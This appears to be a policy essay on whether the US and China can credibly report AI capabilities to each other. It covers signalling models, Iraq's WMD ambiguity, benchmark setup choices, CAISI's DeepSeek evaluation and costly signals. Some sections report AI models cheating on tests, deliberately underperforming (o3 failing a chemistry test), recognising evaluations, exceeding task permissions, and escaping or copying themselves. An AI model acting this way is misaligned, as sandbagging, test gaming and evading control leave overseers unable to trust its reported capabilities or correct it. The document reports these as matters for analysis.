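Ambiguity can be useful even with a single rival. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a big power deciding whether to attack a small one. The small power can pay to develop advanced weapons, which may or may not work, and can then admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, or keep them out. The big power may be a type that always attacks, a type that never does, or an opportunist that attacks if it knows the small power is unarmed but holds back if it knows the small power is armed.

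Inspections can encourage the small power to arm. Suppose it loses 100 from an attack if it is unarmed and 50 if it is armed, and there is a 10% chance that the big power always attacks and a 60% chance that it is an opportunist. (These figures are made up; Baliga and Sjöström use algebra.) With inspections, an opportunist attacks only if the small power is unarmed. An unarmed state therefore faces a 70% chance of attack and an average loss of 70, while an armed state faces a 10% chance and an average loss of 5, so a working weapon is worth 65. Without inspections, the big power can't see the weapon, so having it doesn't change the chance of attack, and its only direct benefit is to reduce the damage. If the chance of attack is 50%, the weapon is worth 25. If the weapon costs 40, the small power would buy it under inspections but might not without them.

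The small power must still arm some of the time, or the big power would have no reason to doubt that it is unarmed. The big power also sometimes attacks states that turn out to be armed, a mistake that inspections would have prevented. Depending on the numbers, ambiguity can benefit both powers, or it can benefit the big power by reducing proliferation but hurt the small one.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that a few small powers are reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists. If the big power takes an eager display of weapons as a sign of recklessness, even a responsible state keeps its weapons hidden. Without that risk, armed states might be expected to invite inspectors to prove they had weapons, which would expose any state that refused as unarmed. A government that proved its AI could disable a foreign power grid might also be suspected of recklessness.

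The argument for ambiguity is weaker for AI as a whole than for weapons, because the United States and China would keep building better models for commercial reasons even if neither feared the other. Ambiguity can replace only investments made for deterrence, such as a hacking model built for the military. The model also leaves out a risk, because its two states never bargain. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* examines states that build up their forces and then negotiate, and finds that each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps similarly thinks that the greatest danger in a race to artificial general intelligence is a long period in which rivals are unsure of each other's capabilities.

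### Iraq before 2003

Iraq is the best-known example of a state that apparently wanted two audiences to believe opposite things. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq's right to resume oil exports depend on giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq essentially lost or destroyed them that year and needed UN inspectors to believe this. But its president, Saddam Hussein, thought chemical weapons had saved Iraq from Iran's larger army in the 1980s, and still saw Iran as the main enemy.

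*Regime Strategic Intent* is part of the 2004 report by Charles Duelfer and the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the American-led invasion. It concludes that Saddam publicly maintained the posture of still having such weapons to deter Iran, while also trying to get sanctions lifted by disarming. The regime "never resolved the contradiction inherent in this approach." Saddam thought Iran would hesitate as long as the UN could not say whether Iraq was disarmed. After his capture, he told an FBI agent that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out, according to an interview summary quoted in The Spokesman-Review.

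On this reading, Saddam was doing the calculation in the threshold example but underestimated the chance of an invasion. For years the Americans had responded to Iraqi violations with nothing worse than occasional air strikes, which a post on the blog Duck of Minerva suggests he may have been willing to accept to keep up the bluff. He thought an invasion very unlikely because he believed that Americans were too afraid of casualties. When the threat became serious in late 2002, he let the inspectors back in and told senior officials to cooperate completely. The inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. Iraq's cooperation was uneven, and the American-led coalition dismissed it as too little, too late.

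Saddam also confused his own side. He first gave his generals the impression that Iraq could resist an invasion with special weapons, then told them in late 2002 that there were none. Even the minister in charge of military industry began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not see why else the Americans would be so confident.

Historians disagree about how much of this was a bluff aimed at Iran. Much of the evidence is testimony from prisoners who feared prosecution, as Duelfer's team acknowledged. Saddam was also a prisoner, and it was convenient for him to tell Americans that he had been worried about Iran. *Regime Strategic Intent* itself reports that Iraqi leaders between 1998 and 2003 saw Iran as more of a long-term danger than an immediate one. According to one of his closest associates, Saddam never discussed deception as a policy.

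*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured Iraqi records, finds no new evidence for the Iran explanation. It proposes instead that Iraqi officials feared punishment for what they had done before 1991, so they admitted only what they thought foreigners already knew. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its subordinates, and that both new admissions and continued denial made an end to sanctions less likely.

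Some of the obstruction had nothing to do with weapons. Saddam believed inspectors could reveal his location to American bombers, so in late 1998 he refused them access to a party headquarters. Iraq had also made its true claim very hard to prove by destroying some of the weapons without UN supervision, which Saddam later admitted was a mistake (Battle 2009, *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*).

Judging by the records, fear of punishment and exposure seems to have mattered at least as much as the bluff. Officials hiding documents and closing doors would have looked much the same to an inspector in Baghdad whatever their motive. Silence can satisfy two audiences if doubt makes both hold back, as in the example of the neighbour and the superpower. Here, doubt may have made Iran more cautious, but it made the United States more willing to attack.

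### What a leader and a follower would each distort

Whether a government has a reason to be candid about its AI depends largely on what its rival would do with the truth. If both governments want the rival to respond in nearly the same way, the reporting government's bias is small in Crawford and Sobel's sense, and even an unverified report can carry information. The table applies this to four kinds of finding. Its entries are inferred from the governments' incentives, since neither government has published enough reports to test them.

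| Finding | A leader's likely distortion | A follower's likely distortion | Where candour is most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber ability | Hides its best tools, while hinting at general strength | Exaggerates to deter, unless it is planning a surprise | Tools that criminals are about to get |
| Copying itself or evading control | Plays down its own cases, or exaggerates the danger to slow the follower | Plays down its own cases, or presents them as a sign of progress | An escape that could cross borders |
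| Failures of safeguards | Hides them from customers and regulators | Hides them, especially in models it can't recall | A trick that works on both countries' models |
| Computing power | Advertises the total, hides what one project uses | Hides illegal imports, exaggerates domestic chips | Mutual disclosure as part of a deal |

**Offensive cyber ability.** Suppose an American company is about to sell a model that can exploit a flaw in software used by hospitals everywhere. If the US government warns China, Chinese hospitals will repair the software, which does little harm to the United States and protects both countries from the same criminals. The US government is much less likely to give that warning if its own spies use the flaw, since the repair would shut them out too. So the two governments could be fairly honest about models that are about to go on sale, but each has strong reasons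 to mislead the other about a model that only its own intelligence agency uses.

**Copying itself or evading control.** A model that escapes and spreads could harm both countries, so both would want to find the copies and shut them down. A useful warning would describe how to recognise the copies, which would reveal little about how the developer trained the model. But if the leading state expects its rival to respond by demanding an end to the whole project, or by attacking it, it might hide an escape until the copies had spread too far for it to deny what happened. The leading state could also exaggerate the danger to persuade its rival to stop, and a rival that suspects this may ignore a true warning.

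Before the two governments agreed on an incident channel, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* had proposed one that would let leaders find out whether an apparent threat was official policy, a machine error or someone else's manipulation. A government that denies ordering an attack wants its rival to believe the denial, whether or not it is true. The denial would be more convincing if it came with technical details that help the rival stop the damage.

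**Failures of safeguards.** Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping someone build, say, a biological weapon. When a government hides a failure, the model looks less dangerous and its developers look more competent, which pleases customers and regulators. But neither Washington nor Beijing gains much from letting terrorists misuse the other's models. Fearon argues in the same RAND and Perry World House collection that advanced AI threatens security mainly because it could give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction.

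A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually fix a weakness after hearing about it, but a company that has published the weights can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Chinese developers have published more of their best models, so they may find it more embarrassing to admit a weakness. A state would find it easiest to report a trick that also works on its rival's models, because then neither side looks uniquely careless.

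CSIS suggests a similar exchange for AI that advises officials in a crisis. Its researchers found that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time in simulated crises. Each country would be safer if the other found and corrected such a tendency before relying on the model. Under its proposal, both governments would commit to testing these systems, without sharing weights or classified data.

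Shared danger gives states much less reason to be honest about computing power, because chips don't threaten both countries the way an escaped model does. A rival would mainly learn from an accurate count who is likely to be ahead next year. A leading state can attract customers by announcing enormous data centres while hiding that it has devoted most of them to a single training run.

A follower under export controls might report the right total number of chips but misreport where they came from. For example, a follower with 600,000 foreign chips and 400,000 domestic ones might report 300,000 and 700,000. Its rival's estimate of its strength would not change, but the rival would think that smuggling was half as large as it is and that the domestic industry was much stronger than it is. The rival might then conclude that the controls were pointless.

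In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI are so closely connected that monitoring them would expose both military and economic secrets. A government would therefore want something in return for an honest account of its chips, most likely an equally detailed account from its rival.

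## How can a test result mislead without a false statement?

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 when testers connected it to the test in one way, and 70.3% when they connected it in another. Both scores are accurate, so an American official could truthfully quote the higher one to impress Beijing or the lower one to look unthreatening.

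### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's standard setup gives every model the same simple interface. A model can keep notes, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. An adapted setup uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with these features and 70.3% without them.

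A more detailed breakdown for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. More reasoning mostly helped on the standard setup, although a little reasoning did worse than none, and it hardly mattered on the adapted setup. The best adapted run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run about $26,000, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the adapted setup's higher score.

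In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the standard setup understated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official score was 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need one setup without any company's special settings. OpenAI's later launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph. Anyone who compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would see a jump of 92 points, but the jump on the standard setup was 55 points.

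A Chinese official who wants to know what Americans could do with the model should look at the adapted score, because nobody planning a serious operation would discard the model's reasoning after every step. Judging which country's models are better requires a common setup, and the answer may still depend on which setup is used. On the standard setup, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, about 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. When each model used its own company's features, the gap was 2.5 points.

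### Choices that move a result

Testers make many other choices before they have a number to report. The table shows which way each can push it.

| Choice | Makes the state look stronger | Makes the state look weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The newest, after all its training | An early or smaller one |
| Unreleased models | Included | Left out |
| Elicitation | Good tools, careful prompts, extra training | A quick attempt with basic tools |
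| Computing budget | Long runs and many attempts | Short runs and one attempt |
| Safeguards | Off, so the model tries every task | On, so it refuses some |
| Benchmarks | Those the model is good at | Those it is bad at |
| Test questions | Old ones it may have seen in training | New, unpublished ones |
| Danger threshold | Low, so the model counts as dangerous | High, so it counts as ordinary |

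The computing budget can greatly affect a test result when a model is allowed to try again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A government could truthfully say that the model fails on 90% of attempts, or that it usually gets in within 20 attempts. The second statement would be more useful to a rival, because real attackers can often try again.

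A finding can also go out of date while remaining true of the version tested. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Three months later it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes as the same model after further training. A government that wanted to play down Chinese AI could keep quoting the July results. Unreleased models are even easier to leave out. OpenAI's safety report, discussed in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model the company has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That would be true even if an internal model had met the threshold earlier.

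Safeguards can make a test result misleading because a model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that can't do it. A tester has to switch refusals off to find out whether a model could help make a weapon, but should leave them on to find out what an ordinary customer could get from it. Reports don't always state which setting was used. For example, the GPT-6 Astra announcement says that in a test of whether models go beyond the task they have permission to do, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The sentence doesn't state whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were on.

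If test questions appeared in a model's training data, the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, a problem that researchers call contamination. For example, a model that can solve half of new questions will score 60% if a fifth of the test appeared in its training data and it gets all of those right ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5$). The developer may not know about the contamination, because training data is too large for anyone to read.

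The last choice is how to label a score. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra in its "Critical" category for hacking, but the United States and China have no common scale for such labels. If one country calls a model dangerous when it completes at least half of a set of attacks, and the other only when it completes at least 80%, a model that completes 65% will be called dangerous only in the first country.

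### The American evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Several of these choices affected a dispute about how far Chinese AI trails American AI. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. In DeepSeek's technical report, the model had looked about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

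| Area | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
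| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

The hacking benchmark uses 285 difficult security puzzles, but CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of them and estimated the rest of its score. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, has a model rewrite a program in a different programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were also not public, though a few outside companies may have seen them. They are hard for AI but not for people. At least two members of the public had solved each one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

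To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability $\theta$, each task has a difficulty $\delta$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most others fail. CAISI converted the capabilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

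To estimate the lag, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It plotted capability against release date and drew one trend line through the best public American models and another through the best public Chinese ones. The American line reaches a given level about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's figures could be correct too. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. The disagreement came from the choice of tests. Even in CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. It lost by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. An official from either country could accurately quote only the rows that favor their own country's model.

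CAISI took some precautions against doing this itself. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, ran DeepSeek with the settings its developer recommended, and gave every model the same limits on computing. But a sceptic could still object to how it weighted the results. CAISI counted each of the five areas equally, so the single hacking benchmark mattered as much as the three in mathematics together. With this weighting, DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by about 20 points, compared with about 14 if you simply average the nine benchmarks. CAISI's choice is defensible, since all the models were close to perfect in mathematics and more tests of that kind would do little to show which was better.

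The unpublished tests prevent one kind of error, but their results are not easy to interpret. DeepSeek's score fell from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, to 44% on the unpublished PortBench, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 81% to 78%. DeepSeek's larger drop could mean that it had seen the public questions in training, or that PortBench is harder for weaker models, wherever they come from. The second explanation fits the result for OpenAI's own small model, GPT-5.4 mini, whose score fell even further, from 73% to 41%.

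Equal limits may also affect models unequally, as ARC-AGI-3's standard setup did. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, tools and computing limits. DeepSeek's performance was also more uneven than a single eight-month lag suggests. It was roughly level with the best American models in mathematics but only matched a small, cheap one in hacking. An American official worried about Chinese cyberattacks would learn more from the hacking result than from the overall lag. Neither measure covers models that Chinese developers had not released.

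### Why a sound test can still meet distrust

CAISI belongs to the department that administers export controls on China, so a Chinese official could accept the mathematics and still wonder why Washington published this evaluation and what it left unpublished. Suppose four equally reasonable sets of benchmarks would put the lag at 4, 6, 8 and 10 months. An agency that ran all four could publish whichever number it liked without stating anything false. There is no sign that CAISI did this, and it says it fixed its benchmarks in advance, but China can't check that claim.

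Some findings make CAISI more credible because they favour DeepSeek. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. As in the cheap-talk model, a report is more convincing when it goes against what the sender is known to want.

It isn't obvious whether Washington would prefer a test to show that Chinese models lag far behind American ones or only slightly. A long lag suggests that export controls are working and that customers should buy American, while a short one helps officials who want tighter controls. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds both that Chinese models perform close to the frontier and that much of their "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences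 in how Chinese models behave, so a good test result would not fully reassure the committee.

Chinese readers can be just as suspicious of a flattering assessment. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that Chinese AI was 3 to 12 months behind and catching up quickly. The Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng (2026) published a translation with an introduction telling readers that the report did not represent objective fact and that its list of threats served as an argument for suppressing China. If officials in Beijing read "China is behind" as advertising and "China is close" as a pretext for sanctions, an American evaluation is unlikely to persuade them.

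CAISI carried out a later evaluation with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and one of its tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Two governments would have to go along with a false result. But Britain is an American ally, so Beijing may not regard its involvement as much of a check. The American models are also unnamed, which makes the comparison hard for anyone else to repeat.

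Three days earlier, the state-run Chinese newspaper China Daily had published *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026). In October the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked above GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Franzen. These results are consistent with each other, because a model can be excellent at general work and mediocre at hacking, and K3.1 Pro had more training than K3. American companies are selective as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI picked its launch graphs partly to make its new models look good, and some of the graphs show no competitors.

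Secret questions make this kind of distrust harder to overcome. In July, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced a programme that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, but it also can't check that they are fair. US officials would object for the same reason if a Chinese institute tested American models on secret questions.

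### When the testers are wrong too

In the cases so far, the testers knew what they were choosing. Testers can also get a wrong result without realising it, which their government will then report in good faith.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of CAISI discovered small errors of this kind only by searching the records of the centre's past tests for cheating. Some models had looked up answers on the internet. Others had crashed a server by flooding it with traffic instead of breaking in through a particular flaw, as the task required. Models had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs on one internal hacking test and about 0.3% on two public benchmarks.

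Errors in the other direction could be much larger. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but revealed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Recognising a test doesn't mean doing badly on it, but in a 2025 study by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 model worked out the right answers to a chemistry test and then deliberately failed it.

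*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much it could matter whether an AI can recognise tests. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is bad, meaning it would deliberately write insecure code. If a bad assistant would do this on 1% of tasks, whether or not it was being tested, then passing 1,000 tests would lower the chance that the assistant is bad to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a bad assistant could recognise every test and behave well during it, the chance would still be 50%, even though it would still be true that the assistant had passed 1,000 tests.

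OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The new models also did slightly worse on one group of biology tests. Mowshowitz worries that they might be underperforming on purpose, though the scores don't show whether they are. If they are, OpenAI, the US government and anyone in Beijing who reads the report would all underestimate the models' biology capabilities.

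A government may also know less than its own companies. O'Brien argues that CAISI and other outside evaluators lack the time and access to test frontier models rigorously, and wants developers to give them more of both, including access to internal test results and information about training data. So an American official might sincerely tell a Chinese counterpart that no American model has a certain dangerous ability, when an American developer has already seen its model use it.

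### Telling error from deceit

Suppose a government reports that its model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and outsiders later get 70% out of the same model. The gap could come from deceit or honest error, and how suspicious the rival should be depends on how reliable testing is. Say the rival started with a 30% suspicion that the government was deceiving it, and thinks a deceiver would leave a gap this large 60% of the time. If testing is so reliable that an honest government would leave such a gap only 10% of the time, the suspicion should rise to

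$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 72\%.$$

If testing is so unreliable that an honest government would do it half the time, suspicion should rise only to about 34%. Changing only the setup moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points, so this level of unreliability may be closer to the truth for some tests.

A government that wants to deceive could exploit this by keeping its misreports within the range of ordinary error. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an AI system might similarly favour misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake. Their examples of people gaming tests include smartphones with software that boosts performance during common benchmarks, and Volkswagen diesel cars that detected emissions tests and temporarily ran cleaner. Software inside the cars proved Volkswagen's intent. Proof that a government had deliberately misreported its capabilities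 would probably be in internal test results and messages between officials, which a rival could get only through a leak or spying.

A government could mislead a rival without lying. It could order a quick test with basic tools, get a low score that understates the system's capabilities, and report it in good faith. The rival would be misled as much as if the government had known the truth. If officials suspected that a thorough test would find something alarming, they might choose the quick one to avoid learning that their report was false. An outsider would find it very hard to distinguish this motive from a shortage of time or money.

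A long series of reports is better at exposing deliberate overstatement than deliberate understatement. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the government that makes them, so errors that always favor it are suspicious. A government whose claims keep turning out too high can blame contaminated tests or cheating models once or twice, but it can look for those errors and correct them. Understatement is easier to excuse because limited elicitation nearly always errs in that direction. Testers with too little time or poor tools will miss some of what a model can do. An honest government with mediocre testers would therefore produce the same string of low reports as a government hiding its best results.

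## Which costly actions would make a report believable?

When other states can't tell from reports alone whether a government is honest, an honest government can back its report with a costly action that a dishonest one wouldn't find worthwhile.

### When a cost separates honest from dishonest

Let $G$ be what a government gains if its rival believes the report. Backing the report with some action costs $C_H$ if the report is honest and $C_D$ if it is a lie. The action separates the two when

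$$C_H < G < C_D.$$

Suppose being believed is worth 4 units, and an action costs an honest government 2 and a dishonest one 5. The honest government gains 2 units by taking the action. The dishonest one would lose 1, so it doesn't take it, and a rival that sees the action can believe the report. If being believed is worth 6 units and the costs stay the same, even the dishonest government gains 1 unit. Both kinds of government then take the action, and the rival learns nothing from it. The gain from being believed about AI may well keep growing as models become more important militarily, so an action that was costly enough to deter liars last year may not be this year.

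Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that a signal's cost has to fall on a hypothetical dishonest sender and may be zero for an honest one. Suppose either kind of government would gain 4 from being believed. A signal that costs an honest government 0 and a dishonest one 5 would be better than one that costs them 2 and 5. A signal that costs both of them 5 would be useless, because neither would send it.

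The condition also assumes that both governments gain equally from being believed. If a successful lie is worth 6 and a believed truth is worth only 4, the liar must lose more than 6 by taking the action. This is a serious problem for a state that wants to show it is weak.

### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make their signals costly. They can tie their hands by creating a cost they will bear only if they break their word, as when a president makes a public promise that voters would punish him for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by spending something now that they can't recover whatever happens. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely, because a leader who has publicly promised to fight finds it hard to back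 down.

Many real actions do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money immediately and improves the state's chances in a war. When he modelled both effects together, bluffing became possible again.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the state bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what it does later. That leaves two other combinations. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. A state bears reducible costs up front but can recover them if it keeps its word. Bomb shelters, for example, are expensive to build but make a war less costly, so a state that means to fight recovers some of the expense.

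CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in 2023. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use them to ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a huge lead in AI to threaten their survival.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example from CSET | Example from Patell and Guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | A public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
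| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | Research on making models follow written rules about sovereignty |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres | Continuing that research in later years |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Keeping AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the US broke its promise |

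Some of these actions would do more than others to separate honest governments from dishonest ones. Patell and Guest admit that developers want models that follow written rules anyway, so paying for the research is weak evidence of restraint. CSET's interpretable models have a similar weakness. They are useful to whoever owns them, so a dishonest government would recover its investment as easily as an honest one. Holding chips abroad would work better, because the United States could use them remotely as long as it kept its promise and would lose them if it didn't. CSET's chip accounting comes closest to backing a capability report, since a government with chips to hide has much more to lose by opening its records.

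### From intentions to capabilities

Most of this work is about a state's intentions, such as whether it will fight, keep a promise or hold back. Some signals can make a state's claims about its capabilities believable even though they don't do so for its intentions.

In Patell and Guest's model, sunk costs can't show a rival whether the United States is restrained or aggressive, which only the United States knows. The United States sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't, the United States acquires AI that would let it dominate the rival, and chooses whether to use it. The sunk cost is the same for both types, but an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding war because it gets a chance to dominate later. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept.

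A state that has a capability can pay less for work that requires it than a state that is only claiming to have it. Suppose a government says that its new model can find and repair flaws in old software, and backs this up by promising to repair the software of every public hospital in the country within a year. If the model is as good as claimed, the work costs \$2 billion. If it isn't, the government has to hire thousands of engineers and spend \$5 billion. If being believed is worth \$4 billion, only a truthful government would take on the work.

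A government could also tie its hands by accepting a penalty if its report turns out to be false. If the penalty is worth 10 units and outsiders would expose a lie half of the time, a lying government would lose 5 on average. Honest reports will sometimes look false too, because testing is unreliable. If that happens 20% of the time, an honest government would lose 2 on average. These are the same figures as in the first example, so with a gain of 4, only honest governments would accept the penalty.

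If better secrecy meant that outsiders would expose only 30% of lies, the expected penalty for lying would fall to 3 and liars would sign up as well. Raising the penalty to 15 would deter liars but not honest governments, because their expected penalties would then be 4.5 and 3. But a workable penalty becomes harder to find as the rate at which honest reports look false approaches the rate at which lies do. If the rates are equal, any penalty large enough to deter liars deters honest governments too. Better testing methods, which the United States and China may share in any case, would therefore make penalties more useful.

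Someone also has to impose the penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for abandoning threats, or didn't punish them at all. A president who deceived Beijing about a secret model might even become more popular.

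An automatic penalty would not depend on voters. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. If a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Washington and Beijing could adopt a smaller version, such as a tariff that returned or a deposit of chips that passed to the other side. But an automatic rule would also punish honest mistakes, and each side would worry that the other might fabricate evidence to trigger it.

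### Strength is easier to show than weakness

To back a claim of strength, a state has to make a sacrifice that a weak state couldn't. Computing power is a promising thing to sacrifice because it is scarce. CNAS (2026) describes how shortages force AI companies to choose between limiting customers' use, raising prices, cutting research, training smaller models and serving a worse product. A state whose companies offer an excellent model cheaply to hundreds of millions of people is using chips that could have trained the next one, and the sacrifice is larger if their methods are inefficient.

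Deployment on this scale is good evidence of how many chips a state has and how reliably its engineers can run them. It is weaker evidence of the model's quality, since a small, mediocre model is often cheaper to serve than a frontier one. A rival can judge quality by testing the product, but then it is relying on the test rather than on the expense of deployment. Reliance on a model can be more revealing. A government that says its AI can defend computer networks could openly put the AI in charge of some important ones. If it were bluffing, hackers would soon breach those networks.

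Companies usually bear the cost of these actions, which makes the signal harder to interpret. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* observes that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. A company may give its model away only to win customers, but a rival state could still interpret the release as a message from the company's government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

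A state can make a claim of weakness believable by doing something a strong state would be unwilling to do. For example, it could accept a limit on training, such as a promise not to train any model above a certain size for two years. A state without enough chips for such a large run would give up little, while a state about to start one would give up its lead. If the weak state loses 2 by accepting the limit, the strong state loses 5, and each gains 4 from being believed, then only the weak state has reason to accept.

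Being believed probably isn't worth the same to both states. A state close to superintelligence has more to fear from sabotage and more to protect, so looking weak might be worth 6 or 10 to it, and it would accept the limit and stay quiet. Patell and Guest's objection to sunk costs applies fully here. A limit on training also does little to constrain a state that has already trained the model it is hiding, unless the limit covers running the model too. It doesn't constrain a state that can break it in secret, so the rival needs some way to monitor compliance.

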